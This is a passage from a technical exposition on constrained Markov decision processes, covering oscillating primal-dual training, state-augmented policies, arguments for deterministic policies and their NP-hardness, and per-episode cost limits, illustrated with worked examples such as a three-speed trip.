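The other is that these constraints did not require the 5% minimum. Without it, the policy assigned more patients to the better treatment and still kept type I error and power under control, but it estimated the difference between the treatments less accurately. When the design also limited the estimation error, dropping the minimum made little difference to patients, so Baas and colleagues preferred to keep it as a protection against selection bias. That protection is the best reason to randomize in these trials, but the CMDP's objective does not include it.

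### Too many states to list

For 200 patients, finding the policy with limits on type I error and power took about five minutes on a laptop. In other problems, such as the bandit with ten billion joint states, the standard linear program would need far too many rows, but the program that Denardo and colleagues use to find the best mixture of priority rules has only $K+1$ rows.

Each round of Denardo and colleagues' column generation takes a multiplier for each constraint from this program and finds the best priority rule for the resulting combined reward. If that rule wouldn't improve the mixture, the mixture is optimal. The work per round grows with the sum of the cubes of the processes' sizes, which is only 10,000 for ten processes of ten states each. They say a few rounds may be enough, but they cannot guarantee it.

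With a single constraint, the two priority rules can be almost identical. Suppose a laboratory can work on only one of several projects at a time and ranks all the stages that the projects can be in. Then some optimal policy randomizes between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring stages. A coin toss at the start decides which of the two stages has priority.

Suppose the optimal mixture uses two rankings, one that meets the constraint with room to spare and one that violates it. At the optimal Lagrange multiplier, both maximize the combined reward, so they can differ only in how they order tied stages. Swapping tied neighbours one pair at a time turns one ranking into the other, and every ranking along the way also maximizes the combined reward. At some swap, the constrained quantity must cross its limit, and a suitable mixture of the rankings just before and after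 that swap meets the constraint exactly. With more than one constraint, mixing $K+1$ rankings, each one swap from the next, may not be enough.

### Training that keeps flipping

The methods so far require the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy from experience, often with a primal-dual method. This method alternates between improving the policy under the current Lagrange multipliers, which set how heavily each constraint is weighted, and adjusting those multipliers. A constraint's multiplier goes up when the constraint is violated and down when there is room to spare. An obvious objection to the randomized optimum is that this kind of training may never produce it.

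The three-speed trip shows the problem. Suppose we leave fuel without a price and start with a price of 0.75 for time. The traveller always chooses the speed with the lowest combined cost, which is slow at prices below 0.8 and fast at prices above it. A slow trip takes 2 units more time than the budget allows and a fast trip takes 3 units less. After each trip, we change the price by a tenth of this difference:

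| Price of time | Speed | Time compared with budget | Next price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | Slow | +2 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | Fast | −3 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | Slow | +2 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | Fast | −3 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | Slow | +2 | 0.75 |

The price is then back where it started, and the cycle repeats. Three of the five trips are slow and two are fast, so the average is exactly the 60/40 optimum. The price stays within a fixed range, so its increases and decreases must balance in the long run, which requires three slow trips for every two fast ones. But at any moment the policy is either "always slow" or "always fast", and whichever is current when training stops is infeasible. Smaller price changes make the price swing less, but the traveller still switches between these two policies.

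Experiments show the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues ran an earlier primal-dual method for 1,000 steps on a two-action problem with optimal probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and its policy kept oscillating. In the blog post that introduced the two-state example, Szepesvári simulates a similar problem whose best probability is one half. If the Lagrange multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, as in most published methods of this type, the policy keeps swinging between its deterministic extremes. If the policy changes more slowly, it settles at one half, but only gradually and after many oscillations. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of this second approach.

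### Keeping the average

One reply is to keep all the policies from training and use them as a mixture. For standard primal-dual methods, this mixture provably gets as close as we like to the optimum if training lasts long enough.

Lu and colleagues consider such mixtures impractical. Storing every intermediate policy takes a lot of memory. The constraints also hold only on average over the random draw of a policy, so any single policy may violate them badly.

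We can partly solve the first problem if we can estimate the expected reward and costs of every stored policy. A small linear program can then find the best weights for the policies, and a corner solution uses at most $K+1$ of them. For the three-speed trip, we would keep "always slow" and "always fast" and delete the rest.

The severity of the second problem depends on how often a policy is drawn. A company that draws one policy and installs it in all its robots gets a fleet that violates the same constraint every day. To get the intended average, the company has to draw again for every episode or install the policies in the right proportions across the fleet.

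### Making the last policy converge

Another reply is to change the training objective so that the final policy is itself close to optimal, a property called last-iterate convergence. The usual method adds a small bonus for randomness, equal to $\tau$ times the policy's entropy. Entropy is zero when the choice of action is deterministic and highest when all actions are equally likely.

With this bonus, each price has a single best policy, and that policy changes gradually with the price. In the three-speed trip, medium speed is so expensive that we can ignore it. If $\lambda$ is the price of time, the best probability $p$ of going slow satisfies

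$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\exp\Big(\frac{4-5\lambda}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $4-5\lambda$ is the amount by which the combined cost of going fast exceeds that of going slow. For $\tau=0.1$, the probability falls from 92% at a price of 0.75 to 8% at a price of 0.85. It passes through 60% at a price of about 0.792.

We start the price at 0.75 again, but now change it by only a hundredth of the expected overrun each time. The probability of going slow is 0.92, then 0.84, 0.75, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.61, and it converges to 0.60. With the earlier step of a tenth, the probability would keep oscillating, because the policy is still very sensitive to the price near 0.8. In most problems the bonus also distorts the policy, so a more accurate result requires a smaller $\tau$. But reducing $\tau$ makes the policy more sensitive to the price, so training then needs even smaller steps.

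Theoretical guarantees bound how many policy updates this takes as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks. In 2023, Ding and colleagues proved a bound that grows as $1/\epsilon^6$ for a single constraint, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. A 2024 method by Müller and colleagues handles several constraints in episodes of fixed length, but its bound grows as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so each halving multiplies it by 1,024. Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) reduced the exponent to 4 for a single constraint, under an assumption that fails for log-linear policies, a common type.

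Lu and colleagues (2026) combine the entropy bonus with a penalty on high prices. They prove a bound of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of constraints, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much work. After an initial phase that finds a good policy for the first price, their method makes one policy update for each price update. With $k$ policy updates per price update, the exponent becomes $2+3/2^k$, which approaches 2 as $k$ grows. They assume that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. Unlike many earlier results, theirs doesn't require that an episode can start in any state.

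Their method converged to the optimum in the problem with two actions. They also tested it on two small grid problems, one with a cliff to avoid and one with landmines on the way to a treasure. It converged faster than five earlier methods, each with its settings tuned by a search, and it did not oscillate.

These problems have only 21 and 25 states, so a linear program could have solved them directly. Training matters most when there are too many states to list, and policies must then rely on a limited set of features. Lu and colleagues extend their bound to this case, but the error from the features must shrink like $\epsilon^4$, so reducing $\epsilon$ by a factor of 10 requires features 10,000 times as accurate. Tests on large control problems have yet to be done.

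### Keeping the price after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the policy's flipping part of the solution. They treat the Lagrange multipliers as part of the state. During training, the agent encounters many combinations of states and multipliers and learns what to do at each multiplier value. After training, it continues to update the multipliers based on the rewards it receives.

In the three-speed trip, the traveller remembers the current price and follows the cycle in the table, so the price determines each speed without any randomization. Every five trips take 25 units of time and cost 13 units of money, so the average time and cost per trip exactly match those of the 60/40 optimum.

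Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, an agent of this kind satisfies its long-run constraints in almost every individual run. Its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the size of the price steps and $B$ is the largest possible gap between a one-step reward and its required average. With a price on time only, $\eta=0.1$ and $B=3$, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.45 per trip, but the actual loss in the cycle is zero.

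The guarantee holds only while the price updates continue. If we stop them and keep the current policy, that policy may be "always slow". The agent must therefore be able to measure its costs after training. It can also go well over budget early on. If the price of time starts at zero, the traveller makes four slow trips before the price reaches 0.8, overrunning the time budget by 8 units in total. This overrun hardly matters over 1,000 trips, but it would over ten.

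*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends this idea to many agents, which agree on the Lagrange multipliers by communicating over a network. The constraint violation vanishes with more rounds of communication, a better-connected network, smaller steps in the multipliers or more flexible policies. In the experiments the step size is fixed, so the multipliers need not converge exactly, but they end up close to the values a central planner would choose.

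*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) uses policies of this kind to control mobile phone networks, where adapting to a new price can mean changing what is switched on. Each switch has a cost, and switches must be a minimum time apart, so the controller can't alternate as freely as the traveller does.

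## The case for requiring a deterministic policy

People who operate a policy may reject a randomized one even if it does better on average. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that "randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel", and argues that deterministic policies are predictable, easy to implement and easier to coordinate between agents. But a deterministic policy would prevent only the random lane changes. The car could still run out of fuel in heavy traffic, because the budget limits only average fuel use. Schmalz and Trevizan likewise note that chance events can push a single trip over a limit under a deterministic policy.

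### The stated reasons

A deterministic policy is a table with one action for each state. Under $K$ constraints, the randomized optimum needs at most $K$ more entries, so it takes little extra storage. Randomization makes a larger practical difference in testing. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that it makes runs harder to reproduce, which complicates debugging. They add that all copies of a product should have the same design, which rules out choosing each copy's design at random.

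Schmalz and Trevizan cite Dolgov and Durfee's *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (2005) on coordination between agents. *Towards a formalization of teamwork with resource constraints*, by Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, gives an example of how randomization can disrupt coordination. Agent A chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and agent B between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The best joint policy plays $a_1$ with $b_2$ 56% of the time and $a_2$ with $b_1$ 44% of the time. If each agent draws its action independently with these probabilities, they play $a_1$ with $b_1$ with probability $0.56\times0.44\approx0.25$, and $a_2$ with $b_2$ equally often. So almost half the time, the team plays a combination that the joint policy never uses. One of these combinations abandons the task, and the other earns nothing and uses 7 units of each agent's resource.

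The agents can avoid this if A tells B what it has drawn, but messages also use up resources. Without messages, the agents' choices must be independent. Paruchuri and colleagues show that this requirement adds nonlinear constraints, so the team's best randomized policy is no longer the solution of a linear program.

This is a good argument against separate random draws, but agents can also share a draw. If both agents can see the state, they can draw a joint deterministic policy from a mixture before the episode starts and then follow it without further messages. Requiring a deterministic policy helps most when the agents cannot share a draw even in advance.

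Schmalz and Trevizan also write that aviation regulations "may not permit" randomized policies. They cite Geißer, Povéda and colleagues (2020), who state outright in *Optimal and Heuristic Approaches for Constrained Flight Planning under Weather Uncertainty* that "current regulations do not allow stochastic policies", but cite no regulation. Elsewhere in the paper, Geißer and colleagues write only that the industry does not yet use such policies and that deterministic ones are "currently viewed as more acceptable" in safety-critical applications. Three of the six authors worked at Airbus, so their paper is good evidence of industry practice, but not of a specific legal ban. A rule that every flight must have a fixed plan would still allow a mixture, because an airline could draw a plan at random before filing it.

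*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) suggests that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment "may be inappropriate", though it finds no reason to exclude randomized policies in most applications. Even in medicine the objection has limits, since clinical trials deliberately assign treatments at random. It is strongest in ordinary care, where choosing at random doesn't benefit the patient or teach anyone anything.

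*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) rules out any randomized policy that might open a dam's gates and drain the reservoir onto a nearby town. But a deterministic policy that opened the gates after unusually heavy rain would also flood the town, so limiting what may happen in any episode addresses this worry more directly than banning randomization.

Another reason is accountability. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári writes that randomization is "just too hard to sell" in many applications.

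### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

With a single constraint, it is easy to find a feasible deterministic policy, if one exists, by ignoring the reward and solving the ordinary MDP of minimizing the cost. But finding the best feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000 in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*.

The Hamiltonian cycle problem asks whether a route along the edges of a graph can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start. No known method solves it efficiently in all cases. The proof turns any such graph into a constrained decision problem, so a fast method for the decision problem would also find the tours. Szepesvári's version has these steps:

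1. Make each of the $N$ vertices a state, and make each edge leaving a vertex an action that moves along that edge with certainty. A deterministic policy then chooses one outgoing edge at each vertex.
2. Pick a start vertex. Each departure from it earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything.
3. Follow a deterministic policy from the start. If the process first returns after $m$ steps, it will repeat the same loop forever, and the policy's value is
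$$1+\gamma^m+\gamma^{2m}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$
If it never returns, the value is 1.
4. The loop cannot visit any other vertex twice. If it did, the process would make the same choices after the second visit as after the first, and would go round in circles without reaching the start. So $m$ is at most $N$, and it equals $N$ only if the loop visits every vertex.
5. Each $m$ gives a different value. The value is therefore $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ exactly when the policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle.
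6. Require the value to be at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ and also at most $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Some deterministic policy satisfies these two constraints exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The translation is short enough to be useful because, with $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the required value is $2^N/(2^N-1)$, and the number of digits needed to write it is proportional to $N$.

With two constraints, it is thus hard even to tell whether a feasible deterministic policy exists. Finding an optimal deterministic policy is hard even with only one constraint. The value $1/(1-\gamma^m)$ falls as $m$ grows, so a Hamiltonian cycle has the lowest value of any loop. If we require only that the value be at least $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ and look for the deterministic policy with the lowest value, that policy follows a Hamiltonian cycle whenever the graph has one.

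Delgrange and colleagues give another proof, using a process without loops. It relies on the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Take the numbers 7, 11, 13 and 19, which sum to 50, and the target 25. The process first moves at random to one of four states, with probabilities $\tfrac{7}{50}$, $\tfrac{11}{50}$, $\tfrac{13}{50}$ and $\tfrac{19}{50}$. In each state the decision-maker chooses the left or right exit. Each exit must be reached with probability at least $\tfrac12$, so a deterministic policy meets the constraints only if the numbers for the states where it chooses left add up to exactly 25.

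No combination of the numbers sums to exactly 25. The closest sums are $11+13=24$ and $7+19=26$. A randomized policy can reach 25 by going left from the states for 11 and 13, and from the state for 7 with probability $\tfrac17$, which adds the missing 1. A deterministic policy must assign each number as a whole, so choosing one requires searching over combinations.

### Why the linear program avoids this search

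For randomized policies, the two constraints in the Hamiltonian proof only add two rows to a linear program over occupancy measures. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a solution satisfies both constraints without yielding a tour. If we keep only the edges that the example uses, the graph has five vertices and six edges. Vertex 1 leads to 2 and to 4. Vertices 2 and 3 lead only to each other. Vertex 4 leads to 5, and 5 leads back to 1.

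This graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, because a process that goes to vertex 2 can never return to vertex 1. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, a Hamiltonian cycle through five vertices would have value $\tfrac{32}{31}$. There are only two deterministic policies: going from 1 to 2, which has value 1, and going from 1 to 4, which gives a three-step loop with value $1/(1-\tfrac18)=\tfrac87$.

Now suppose that at each visit to vertex 1 the process goes to 4 with probability $\tfrac14$ and otherwise to 2. Its value $V$ satisfies

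$$V=1+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18\,V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1}{1-\tfrac1{32}}=\frac{32}{31}.$$

This policy has the same value as a tour, even though every episode consists of some triangular loops followed by moving back and forth between 2 and 3 forever. By changing the probability, we can get any value between $\tfrac78$ and 1. We can therefore check whether a randomized policy can meet the two constraints by solving two ordinary MDPs, one to find the lowest value of any policy and one to find the highest.

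Hamiltonian cycles are still among the corners of the linear program's feasible set. Eshragh and colleagues report that every other corner randomizes at exactly one vertex, which is consistent with the bound of one extra action when one total is fixed. Solving the linear program therefore finds a corner quickly, but the policy at that corner may be randomized.

The trick works only because the process can get trapped. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the value $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ in a problem where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities, and the probabilities of entering each vertex must also add up to 1. This constraint prevents the adversary from trapping the process away from its start, so even with randomization the adversary can reach that value only with Hamiltonian cycles or mixtures of them. Computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is therefore NP-hard.

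Randomizing also loses its computational advantage when the objective or the constraints combine rewards with different discount factors. Feinberg showed that finding the best state-wise randomized policy is then NP-hard too.

### Adding on/off variables

The number of deterministic policies is the product of the numbers of actions in all the states. In the models that Delgrange and colleagues tested, it often exceeded $10^{10{,}000}$, so checking every policy is hopeless. Dolgov and Durfee instead turn the problem into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each action in each state gets an on/off variable $d(s,a)$, with

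$$\sum_a d(s,a)\le 1,\qquad x(s,a)\le M\,d(s,a),\qquad d(s,a)\in\{0,1\}.$$

At most one action per state can be on, and actions that are off have zero occupancy. The constant $M$ must be large enough not to restrict the occupancy of the action that is on.

Solvers usually begin by allowing fractions for the on/off variables. For the three-speed trip with $M=1$, this gives the 60/40 policy. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If slow is on, the other speeds are off and the trip takes too long. If slow is off, the traveller can use only medium and fast, and any chance of going fast pushes average fuel use above 5, so only medium is left. Two cases are enough here, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

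With a discount factor below 1, $M=1/(1-\gamma)$ is always large enough, because the occupancies add up to that number. Schmalz and Trevizan show that choosing $M$ is harder in undiscounted problems. A commuter who always waits for trains makes two attempts on average, so $x(\text{wait})=2$. With a budget of 6 dollars, this is the only feasible deterministic policy, but $M=1$ would exclude it, and the solver would wrongly report that no solution exists. But if $M$ is as large as a million, a solver that treats 0.000001 as zero may treat an action as off while giving it an occupancy of 1, so the resulting policy may not be deterministic.

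Schmalz and Trevizan prove that $M=p^{-n}$ always works, where $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ is the number of states before the goal, and that some problems need an $M$ this large. With $p=\tfrac12$ and $n=50$, $p^{-n}$ is about $10^{15}$. Their practical method starts with a small $M$ and multiplies it by a fixed factor until the solver finds a feasible policy. Dividing that policy's cost by the lowest action cost gives a safe value of $M$ for a final run. If the problem has no feasible policy, this procedure never stops. Many solvers can also enforce the rule of one action per state directly, without $M$.

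Delgrange and colleagues used a related program to approximate the trade-offs between objectives for deterministic policies in 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states.

Geißer and colleagues use a method for flight planning that requires less computation. They find the best mixture of deterministic policies by column generation, and if they need a single deterministic policy, they take the lowest-cost feasible one generated along the way. The gap between its cost and that of the randomized optimum bounds how much worse it can be than the best deterministic policy. But the method can fail to find a feasible deterministic policy even when one exists. In their tests, some of the deterministic policies missed the required arrival window, mostly by less than 20 seconds.

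### Searching with prices or with part of the map

Schmalz and Trevizan compare the mixed-integer program with two search algorithms that avoid listing every state. One, which they call LAny, was published by Hong and Williams in 2023. Like CARL, the algorithm for finding the best randomized policy, LAny first looks for the best weights on the constrained costs, but it also keeps the best feasible policy it finds. If this doesn't prove that policy optimal, LAny lists the deterministic policies in increasing order of combined cost under those weights. It stops when every remaining policy must cost at least as much as the best feasible one found so far.

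In the three-speed trip, slow and fast tie at the optimal Lagrange multipliers, but neither is feasible, so LAny moves on to medium, the only policy left, which is feasible. The search is short because there are only three policies, but in a large problem LAny may have to go through thousands of infeasible policies first.

Schmalz and Trevizan's own algorithm, i2-dual-det, applies the mixed-integer program to a small part of the problem and extends it as needed. It treats states at the edge of that part as endings, each with an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. The algorithm finds the best deterministic policy for this partial problem, adds the edge states that the policy can reach, and repeats. When the policy no longer reaches the edge, it is optimal, because every alternative has at least as high a cost even when its remaining cost may be underestimated. These estimates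 take the constraints into account, while those in LAny treat each cost separately.

To predict which algorithm will do better, Schmalz and Trevizan divide problems into three groups. A problem is trivial if the best policy without constraints is already feasible. It is linearisable if, at some prices, the policy with the lowest combined cost is feasible. The three-speed trip is linearisable because at prices of 20 for time and 12 for fuel, medium totals 147 and the other speeds total 153. Any feasible problem with one constraint is also linearisable, because a high enough price makes the constrained cost decisive. All other problems are "interesting". For example, a problem is interesting if its only feasible deterministic policy lies strictly inside the convex hull, because such a policy never has the lowest combined cost.

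Their experiments used 30 instances of each problem, and each algorithm had 30 minutes, 4 GB of memory and one processor core per instance. The table adds up the instances solved to proven optimality, for the problems that at least one method could solve. It shows the version of i2-dual-det that does without $M$:

| Type of problem | Instances | Mixed-integer program alone | LAny | i2-dual-det |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
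| Drone rescue with a fuel limit | 120 | 0 | 109 | 26 |
| Elevators with limits on waiting and travel times | 120 | 120 | 97 | 68 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Printing with unreliable components | 210 | 0 | 120 | 145 |
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres | 270 | 92 | 30 | 263 |

Which search performs better depends largely on the constraints. When the printing problem had no effective limits, LAny solved all 60 instances and i2-dual-det solved none. When the policy had to avoid any risk of failure and stay within a tight limit on the use of certain components, i2-dual-det solved all 60 in about 17 seconds each and LAny solved none. In one block-stacking problem, reducing the permitted average number of destroyed blocks from 0.2 to 0.17 raised LAny's average time from 0.2 seconds to 14 minutes, and i2-dual-det's from 1.6 to 17 seconds.

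The flat-tyre problems are linearisable, but LAny still did badly on them. With Lagrange multipliers that make a feasible policy optimal, many infeasible policies are also optimal, so the search is unlikely to pick a feasible one.

Only the plain mixed-integer program solved every elevator instance. It has to consider all states from the start, which works on small problems but not on large ones. The heuristics also affect which algorithm is faster. LAny was faster than i2-dual-det on most of the block-stacking problems, but slower on all of them when it used estimates closer to those of i2-dual-det.

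The searches also differ when no feasible policy exists. In a small block-stacking problem with impossible constraints, i2-dual-det detected the infeasibility within a second, while LAny had gone through 3,000 policies after 30 minutes without reaching an answer.

### An approximation with a guarantee

Unlike these methods, which can be slow in the worst case, McMahan's algorithm always runs in polynomial time, but the policy it finds may earn slightly less reward than the best deterministic one. The algorithm applies to processes with a fixed number of steps $H$, and an extension covers discounted processes that never end.

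The usual way to solve an MDP is to work backwards from the last step. A shared budget complicates this, because how much the policy can spend after one chance event depends on what it would spend after the others. McMahan therefore swaps the objective and the constraint, so the algorithm minimizes cost while earning at least a given amount of reward, rather than maximizing reward within a budget.

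Each state now carries a second piece of information, the value $v$ that the policy still owes. In state $s$, the policy chooses an action $a$ and an amount $v(s')$ to owe in each possible next state, subject to

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ge v.$$

The algorithm can now work backwards and find the lowest cost for every combination of state and owed value. At the start state, it picks the largest owed value whose lowest cost fits within the budget.

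With a budget of 6 dollars and any $H$ of at least 3, the best value a deterministic policy can achieve from the commuter's home is $-38$, where rewards are minus the number of minutes. Walking to the platform takes 10 minutes, so the policy must achieve at least $-28$ from there. Waiting for a train takes 20 minutes and succeeds half the time, so the policy must achieve at least $-16$ after a full train, because $-20+\tfrac12(-16)=-28$. Only a taxi achieves $-16$. The policy is therefore the clock rule, which waits for one train and takes a taxi if that train is full.

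This policy tracks the value owed, so it can take different actions in the same state. This memory cuts the average journey to 38 minutes, from 50 under the best policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

Two difficulties remain before the method is fast. There can be exponentially many possible owed values, and there are many ways to divide a debt between the next states. Finding the cheapest division is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one has to choose the best set of items under a limit, and it is NP-hard by itself. The algorithm handles the next states one at a time and keeps a running total of the value promised so far. It also rounds owed values and running totals down to multiples of

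$$\delta=\frac{\epsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward and $S$ is the number of states.

Rounding down makes the debts slightly easier to meet, so it can reduce the reward but cannot raise the cost above that of an exact solution. The algorithm either correctly reports that no feasible policy exists or returns a policy that respects the budget and earns within $\epsilon$ of the best that any deterministic policy with memory can earn. With $A$ actions and rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$, its running time is

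$$O\!\left(\frac{H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3}{\epsilon^3}\right).$$

If rewards are nonnegative, another version guarantees a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the best reward, and its running time depends only on the logarithm of the range of rewards.

These bounds are polynomial but large. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 8, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives $2\times10^{15}$ before any constant factor. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the searches that Schmalz and Trevizan tested may still be better for problems of practical size, even though they have no such guarantee.

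Memory also invalidates the Hamiltonian proof, which relies on the process making the same choice whenever it returns to a vertex. If vertex 3 in the five-vertex graph also led to vertex 1, a process that counted its steps could go from 1 to 2, 3, 2, 3 and back to 1. It would return every five steps, and so have the value of a tour, without ever visiting 4 or 5. The subset sum proof still applies, because the process makes only one choice per episode and memory doesn't help. Finding an exact solution therefore remains NP-hard with memory, although finding an approximate one is not.

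When a deterministic policy depends on history, agents who see the same history can still work out each other's next action. But the policy can no longer be written as a table with one action per state, and an observer who sees only the current state cannot tell what it will do.

### What stays hard

McMahan's method covers one constraint on the average cost, or one almost-sure or anytime constraint. It doesn't cover several constraints at once, or chance constraints, which limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget. McMahan reported in 2024 that these problems have no efficient approximation in general unless P = NP. Even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard with a single chance constraint, or with two constraints of the other kinds.

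The list of numbers with the target 25 shows why a second constraint matters. With only an upper limit on the probability of going left, a deterministic policy can always satisfy the limit by going right, and it loses a little reward by rounding. A second constraint that sets a minimum rules this out, so the policy must hit the target exactly, and one that only comes close is infeasible.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, when the running cost is limited, an efficient algorithm can reach the optimal value if the policy is allowed to exceed the limit slightly. McMahan also expects that special cases with several constraints may have efficient approximations.

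## The case for limiting the cost of every episode

A CMDP limits only averages, so an optimal policy can break a limit in many or even all episodes. In the three-speed trip, the 60/40 policy is within both budgets on average, but every slow trip takes too long and every fast trip burns too much fuel. This may not matter to a company that only looks at its monthly totals, but it will matter to a traveller with a connecting flight.

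How often and how far episodes overrun depends partly on how the policy randomizes. Take an episode of ten steps. At each step the decision-maker can work, which earns 1 and costs 1, or rest, which earns and costs nothing. The total cost may average at most 2. Each of these policies uses the whole budget and earns 2 on average:

| Policy | Episodes over budget | Average overrun in those episodes |
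| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw once: always work with probability 0.2, otherwise always rest | 20% | 8 |
| Draw at every step: work with probability 0.2 | 32% | 1.5 |
| Work at the first two steps, then rest | 0% | – |

The mixture goes over budget less often than the policy that draws at every step, but its overruns are more than five times as large. It is better if every overrun does the same damage, and worse if the damage grows with the size of the overrun. The last policy never goes over budget because it tracks how much of the budget it has used.

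Even a policy that doesn't randomize can go over budget in some episodes because of chance events. The commuter who takes a taxi only if the first train is full, for example, spends 12 dollars on half of all mornings. To prevent this, we have to change the constraint so that it limits the cost of each episode.

### Almost-sure and anytime constraints

Let $C_t$ be the cost at step $t$ and $b$ the limit. An almost-sure constraint applies to the total cost of the episode:

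$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t} C_t\le b\Big)=1.$$

An anytime constraint applies to the running total after every step:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{i\le t} C_i\le b\ \text{ for every } t\Big)=1.$$

The anytime and almost-sure constraints differ only if some costs are negative, because otherwise the running total never falls. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by McMahan and Zhu, gives the example of a car, where fuel used is the cost, the tank's capacity is the limit and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the car starts with a full 60-litre tank. Reaching the first filling station takes 70 litres, the driver adds 50 litres there, and the rest of the route takes 30. The total is $70-50+30=50$ litres, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

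Under either constraint, randomization adds nothing. To prove this, take a problem with finitely many states, actions, possible costs and steps, and a randomized policy $\pi$ that never breaks the limit. By Kuhn's theorem, some mixture of deterministic policies $d_1,\dots,d_n$, which may depend on the history, gives every episode the same probability as $\pi$ does. Let $w_i>0$ be the probability of drawing $d_i$. If $d_i$ broke the limit with some positive probability $q$, then $\pi$ would break it with probability at least $w_i q$, which is also positive. So none of the policies in the mixture ever breaks the limit. The reward of $\pi$ is the average of their rewards,

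$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,J_r(d_i)\le\max_i J_r(d_i),$$

so the best of them does at least as well as $\pi$.

The argument works for any number of limits. It fails for expectation constraints because a mixture can be within an average budget even if some of the policies in it exceed that budget, as with the 60/40 policy.

McMahan and Zhu give a more direct construction. At each history, their new policy takes whichever of $\pi$'s possible actions has the highest expected reward from then on. Every episode that the new policy can produce is one that $\pi$ could have produced, so no new overruns appear.

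If every trip must respect both limits, the three-speed traveller has to go at medium speed, at a cost of 7. Schmalz and Trevizan write that this policy would be preferable in many practical applications, even though it costs more than the 60/40 mix.

### Keeping track of the cost so far

The best policy under a strict limit is deterministic, but it usually can't be a table with one action per state, because the right action also depends on how much of the limit is left. An example by McMahan and Zhu, with numbers added, shows how much this can matter. At the first step, the decision-maker faces a repair bill of either 10 dollars or nothing, with equal probability. At the second step, they can spend 10 dollars on a job that earns 100 dollars. No episode may cost more than 10 dollars.

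A decision-maker who remembers the bill takes the job whenever the repair was free, and earns 50 on average. One who forgets the bill can never take the job, because the total might come to 20 dollars, so they earn nothing.

If an average budget of 10 dollars replaces the strict limit, the forgetful decision-maker can toss a coin and take the job half the time, because repairs cost 5 dollars on average. This also earns 50 on average, but a quarter of all episodes now cost 20 dollars. Ruling out 20-dollar episodes would require lowering the average budget to 5 dollars, and then the forgetful decision-maker would earn nothing again.

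The decision-maker needs to remember only the running total of costs. McMahan and Zhu therefore add this total to the state and remove every action that could push it over the limit. The result is an ordinary MDP without constraints, in which some deterministic policy is optimal. The method must also remove actions that stay within the limit now but could lead to a state where every action could exceed it.

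The size of the new problem depends on how many different running totals can occur. If costs are non-negative whole dollars and the limit is 100 dollars, there are at most 101 possible totals. With arbitrary decimal costs, the number of totals can double at every step. In one of McMahan and Zhu's tests, with random decimal costs, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. Their approximation, which rounds the totals and may exceed the limit by up to 10%, took 2 seconds for 100 steps.

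If even a small excess is unacceptable, we can run the approximation with a correspondingly lower limit. The policy then respects the original limit, but its reward is only guaranteed to match the best possible under the lower one. That can be much less, because slightly lowering a strict limit can sharply reduce the best possible reward, as it does for a commuter whose limit falls a cent short of the parking fee.

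### Why strict limits are hard to plan for

A linear program can efficiently find the best randomized policy under average budgets. Under a strict limit, McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard, even with a single state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs and rewards. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, with one item offered at each step. The decision-maker can pack the item or leave it, and packing it earns a reward equal to its value and adds a cost equal to its weight. A deterministic policy that respects the limit is a set of items that fits in the knapsack, and randomizing can't improve on the best such set.

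With two limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, because it can require solving a subset sum problem. Suppose four jobs take 7, 11, 13 and 19 hours, the numbers from the earlier example, and two machines have 25 hours each. Every way of assigning the jobs then overloads one machine. If the limits applied only to averages, the decision-maker could toss a coin for each job and give both machines an average load of 25 hours.

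Unless P = NP, this also rules out efficient algorithms that approximate the best reward without exceeding either limit, because any such algorithm would have to find a feasible policy.

### Allowing a few violations

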